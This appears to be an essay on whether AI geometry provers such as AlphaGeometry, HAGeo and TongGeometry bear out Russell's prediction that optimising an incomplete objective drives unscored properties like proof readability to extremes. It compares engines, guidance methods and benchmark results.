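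If this process settles in a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective mentions, and so improve its score. The state would then not be final.

A minimum need not be a disaster, and the main theorem describes when it is. It has two conditions:

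- For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- The minimum of at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, provided that the minimum is low enough for that level.

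A small example shows how much depends on the minimum. Two attributes, x and y, satisfy x + y ≤ 10. The person's utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, and the machine's objective is x alone. The best state for the person is x = y = 5.

| Lowest possible y | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x = 5, y = 5 | −0.06 |
| 0 | x = 10, y = 0 | −1.00 |
| −10 | x = 20, y = −10 | −1,024 |

In all three rows, the machine has the same objective and ignores y. It does no harm in the top row because y cannot fall below 5 there.

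Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the machine must hold constant every attribute its objective omits, and the objective is correct for the rest. They add that this is hard to arrange when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

An unscored property can survive if something other than the objective preserves it. In AlphaGeometry, the engine might preserve readability, because DDAR cannot write a polynomial of 16,172 terms, even if one would settle the problem at once.

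### Changing the engine

If the engine keeps proofs readable, a different engine with the same test of success should produce unreadable ones. Sinha and colleagues provide this comparison. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the number of solved problems from 25 to 27, but the method did not produce synthetic proofs for the two new ones. AlphaGeometry2 later solved all 30 problems with an engine of the same type as the original. Both theorems therefore have synthetic proofs, and the unreadable output came from Wu's method.

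The combination may have cost more readable proofs than these two. The run ended as soon as either program succeeded, and Wu's method usually needed only seconds. Sinha and colleagues' counts imply that, of the 13 problems both programs could solve, AlphaGeometry needed auxiliary points from its language model for five. On these five, Wu's method would probably finish first, and the run would end with an elimination although AlphaGeometry could have found a synthetic proof. (Sinha and colleagues report which problems each program solves, not which program was faster.)

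Wu's method is still not an example of Russell's prediction, because it follows a fixed procedure and optimizes nothing. Its polynomials grow because of how pseudo-division works. But a test that checks only whether a proof succeeds would not reject one for containing large polynomials.

### Changing what guides the engine

The opposite comparison keeps a rule-based engine and changes what proposes the auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues tried two alternatives to their language model. One was a list of 18 heuristics that Chou and his coauthors wrote for their provers. For example, if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, the program extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. The other was GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which received instructions and examples of the engine's language.

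Duan and colleagues removed the neural network altogether. Their program HAGeo first tries its engine alone. If that fails, it draws the figure with numerical coordinates and looks for points with a special position, such as:

- a point where at least three lines or circles meet
- a midpoint that happens to lie on another line or circle
- the foot of a perpendicular that happens to lie on another line

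HAGeo also tries some random constructions. In each attempt, it chooses points in six rounds and then reruns the engine. It made up to 4,096 attempts per olympiad problem.

TongGeometry, described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), uses two language models. One suggests the next construction, and the other, the value model, estimates how many steps remain. The search therefore favours constructions that seem close to a solution.

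| What proposes the points | Engine | IMO-AG-30 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AlphaGeometry | 14 |
| GPT-4 | AlphaGeometry | 15 |
| Human-designed heuristics | AlphaGeometry | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Random choice | HAGeo | 25 |
| HAGeo's heuristics | HAGeo | 28 |
| TongGeometry without the value model | TongGeometry | 28 |
| TongGeometry with the value model | TongGeometry | 30 |

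These guides have little in common, and their success varies widely. But in every row, the proof consists of statements about angles, lengths, lines and circles, because the engine can produce only these. For GPT-4 and the human heuristics, this follows from the design of the program, and nobody reports grading the proofs. Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

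HAGeo's proof of Problem 6 from 2008 illustrates what a reader sees. The problem is about a circle with centre I that touches four lines. HAGeo adds two feet of perpendiculars, E and F, so that angles BEI and BFI are right angles. E and F therefore lie on the circle with diameter BI, as do two of the points where the lines touch the circle around I. HAGeo prints this in symbols and short English phrases, such as "is tangent to", and a contestant might write each of the steps.

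Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25 because they found a false step in its proof of Problem 1 from 2020. Step 9 starts from ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE, and concludes that two other angles are equal. This would follow if M, N and E were on one line, since ∠ONM and ∠ONE would then be equal as directed angles, but the proof never shows that the three points are on one line. The engine's restrictions did not guarantee a correct proof, though they did make the mistake visible to someone who reads the step.

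**Two guides on the same problem.** TongGeometry also solved Problem 4 from 2024, the one about angles KIL and YPX. AlphaGeometry2 had added a point E with a right angle and multiplied several ratios. TongGeometry instead added Z, the reflection of A in the incentre I. Its argument can be condensed as follows:

- The incircle is symmetric about I, so reflecting the line AC in I gives the other tangent parallel to AC, which is the one through X. Hence XZ is parallel to AC. In the same way, YZ is parallel to AB.
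- Since Z is on line AP, ∠[ZP, ZY] = ∠[AP, AB] = ∠[CP, CB]. So C, P, Y and Z lie on one circle, and a similar argument puts B, P, X and Z on another.
- I and K are the midpoints of AZ and AC, so IK is parallel to ZC and ∠AIK = ∠AZC. By the circle through C, P, Y and Z, this angle equals ∠PYX. Similarly, ∠AIL = ∠PXY.
- Angle KIL is therefore the sum of two angles of triangle PXY, and adding the third angle, YPX, gives 180°.

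This proof is easier to follow than AlphaGeometry2's, and the symmetry of the incircle explains why Z is useful. According to Zhang and colleagues, the official solution uses the same point. TongGeometry found two versions of the proof, with 33 and 46 steps, and a gold medallist from the 2024 IMO judged both correct. The printed steps are less pleasant to read than the outline above. Many of the facts they cite are labelled 0 with no reason given, apparently because the engine already had them before it added Z.

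The engine therefore determines what kinds of steps a proof can contain, but not how good the proof is. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry both use angles and similar triangles and stop when they reach the goal, yet one system's proof explains the theorem much better than the other's.

### Taking the engine away

Chervonyi and colleagues nearly removed the engine by having their language models write whole proofs and using the engine only afterwards, to check individual steps. The check could catch invalid inferences, references to rules or points that don't exist, and impossible constructions such as the intersection of two parallel lines. With 32 samples for each IMO problem, the models completed no proof, though most of their steps were valid, and small models did about as well as large ones. The paper's conclusion describes the models as quite capable of generating full proofs, which is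 too strong for this result.

The steps kept the engine's form even though the engine was not running. The models had been trained on hundreds of millions of proofs that the engine generated, and they reproduced its rules and predicates without any reward for readability. So the experiment shows that an engine can also shape proofs through training data, but not what a model would produce without training on such proofs.

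In 2024, models without this training did badly. Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for complete proofs in ordinary language, and it solved none of the 30 problems. On a collection of 225 olympiad problems, Zhang and colleagues credited two newer OpenAI models with two and six solutions, some of which assumed the theorem they were supposed to prove. These results don't show how well current models would do.

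Newer models can write proofs in prose and are free to use coordinates when those are easier. The solutions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published to Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, that year's geometry problem, could show whether their models did so. HAGeo solved the problem by synthetic steps within 20 seconds, so coordinates weren't necessary. A single problem can't show how often models use coordinates when they don't need to.

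### Other explanations

AlphaGeometry rewards readability indirectly, because its pruning favors short proofs, which are usually easier to read. But pruning can only choose among proofs that the engine can write. In the six-point problem from 2008, Wu's method added no points to the figure, so there was nothing to prune, and the remainder would still have had thousands of terms.

**Training on the engine's proofs.** The language model might propose points that lead to tidy arguments because it was trained on so many of the engine's proofs. This training does help it solve problems. Trinh and colleagues pretrained the model on all the proofs, most of which need no auxiliary point, then fine-tuned it on those that do. Without the pretraining, AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems instead of 25. The researchers suggest that good auxiliary points depend on the details of the engine, so a model does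 better if it can predict what the engine will derive.

Training on the engine's proofs makes the auxiliary points convenient for the engine, but not necessarily natural for a person. The human heuristics and HAGeo use no such training, and their proofs contain the same kinds of step, so readable steps don't depend on it.

The choice of problems may have helped keep the proofs readable. IMO-AG-30 contains only problems that fit AlphaGeometry's language, and problems about equal angles and circles are more likely than most to have proofs in those terms. The people who set olympiad problems also usually know a neat solution. But suitable problems aren't enough to make proofs readable, since Wu's method produced algebraic eliminations for the same problems.

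The selection matters more for problems that AlphaGeometry fails to solve, which are left out when only finished proofs are judged. If a theorem has no synthetic proof within reach of the search, AlphaGeometry prints nothing, whereas an algebraic prover may print thousands of terms. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. With a smaller search than in the original tests, AlphaGeometry solved 118 of the 161 easiest problems, two of the 43 rated between 5 and 6, and none of the 22 rated higher. AlphaGeometry2 has a similar limit. Chervonyi and colleagues tried it on 30 of the hardest problems from past IMO shortlists, and it solved 20. So AlphaGeometry's proofs are readable partly because the engine produces no proof when a theorem would need other methods.

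AlphaGeometry's designers favored readability when they chose its engine. Chou, Gao and Zhang designed their methods to produce readable proofs, and the engine extends one of those methods. Trinh and colleagues write that AI researchers are not interested in computer algebra and prefer search methods, which are more "human-like". Chervonyi and colleagues give a similar reason for the synthetic approach, and add that such a method should be easier to transfer to other fields. This supports the engine explanation, but it also means that the steps are readable by design. The choice of engine affected every proof, so the program did not need to score each one for readability.

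### Did the added points become extreme?

Some things a reader cares about depend on the search rather than the engine. The search can add many points or few, and the points can be familiar or strange. If Russell's prediction applies anywhere in AlphaGeometry, it should apply to the choice of these points.

The number of added points has mostly stayed small. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the 30 problems when Trinh and colleagues reduced the search from 16 rounds of constructions to two, so most of the problems it can solve need at most two constructions. The engine can solve 14 with no added points. In AlphaGeometry2, a single search tree worked best with a depth of four. Its proof of Problem G7 adds 13 points, while the three other solutions that Chervonyi and colleagues discuss in detail add one, one and four.

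Each extra point enlarges the figure that the engine has to work through, and long sequences of constructions are harder for a language model to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that TongGeometry fails on problems that need several new points, and they suspect that training examples become exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows. These difficulties are one reason a search designed to find proofs quickly favors small figures, even though it isn't designed to make proofs readable.

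There is better evidence of drift in how strange the points are. Chervonyi and colleagues call some of AlphaGeometry2's constructions unconventional or counter-intuitive, and parts of its design encourage variety. One of its search trees makes the model begin equally often with each of several kinds of statement. The training data may also contribute. Trinh and colleagues found that most of their random theorems lacked the symmetry that people like in a theorem, so training on them would do little to make a model prefer symmetric constructions.

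However, a point can be strange without being extreme, and we should expect extremes only if moving further in one direction keeps improving the score, even slightly. If strangeness has no effect on the score, the points will be a mixture of familiar and strange. HAGeo's results suggest that familiar points even have an advantage. The table compares its heuristics, which favour points where lines and circles meet, with random choice, each given 2,048 attempts per problem.

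| Difficulty | Problems | Random points | HAGeo's heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 1 |

A person would probably also notice points with a special position in the figure, although Duan and colleagues did not ask readers about this. If people do notice them, rewarding success favours natural points to some extent.

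None of this rules out a slow drift toward less readable proofs. Chervonyi and colleagues chose their examples because the solutions were striking, so these may be stranger than the other proofs. A better test would be to count the auxiliary points in the first AlphaGeometry's and AlphaGeometry2's proofs of the same problems, and to ask olympiad students, without telling them the source, which points they would have considered. If AlphaGeometry2's stronger search consistently used more or stranger points, that would support the prediction.

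### A case outside the prediction's conditions

The prediction concerns properties that a system can sacrifice for a better score, so AlphaGeometry's readable steps don't refute it. AlphaGeometry cannot write a polynomial or a page of coordinates, even if doing so would improve its score. In the example with x and y, its engine belongs in the top row of the table, where the unscored attribute has a high minimum. The designers could guarantee that minimum because they knew exactly which property they wanted to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about cases in which nobody can list all the properties that need protecting.

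The length of a proof and the number of added points can vary, but the conditions hold only in part for these too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine keeps improving its objective for as long as it can. AlphaGeometry stops searching once it reaches the goal, and it gets no credit for going further. Pruning then shortens the proof, and a small figure often helps the search instead of competing with it. Even a clear exception would not contradict Russell, who says only that unconstrained variables will "often" become extreme.

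The combination of AlphaGeometry with Wu's method is closer to the situation he had in mind, because it can give up readability for speed, and it probably did so on several problems. Researchers could test the prediction properly by training a program to choose between a synthetic and an algebraic engine and rewarding it only for fast solutions. If the program kept returning angle chases for problems that elimination would solve faster, that would be evidence against the prediction.
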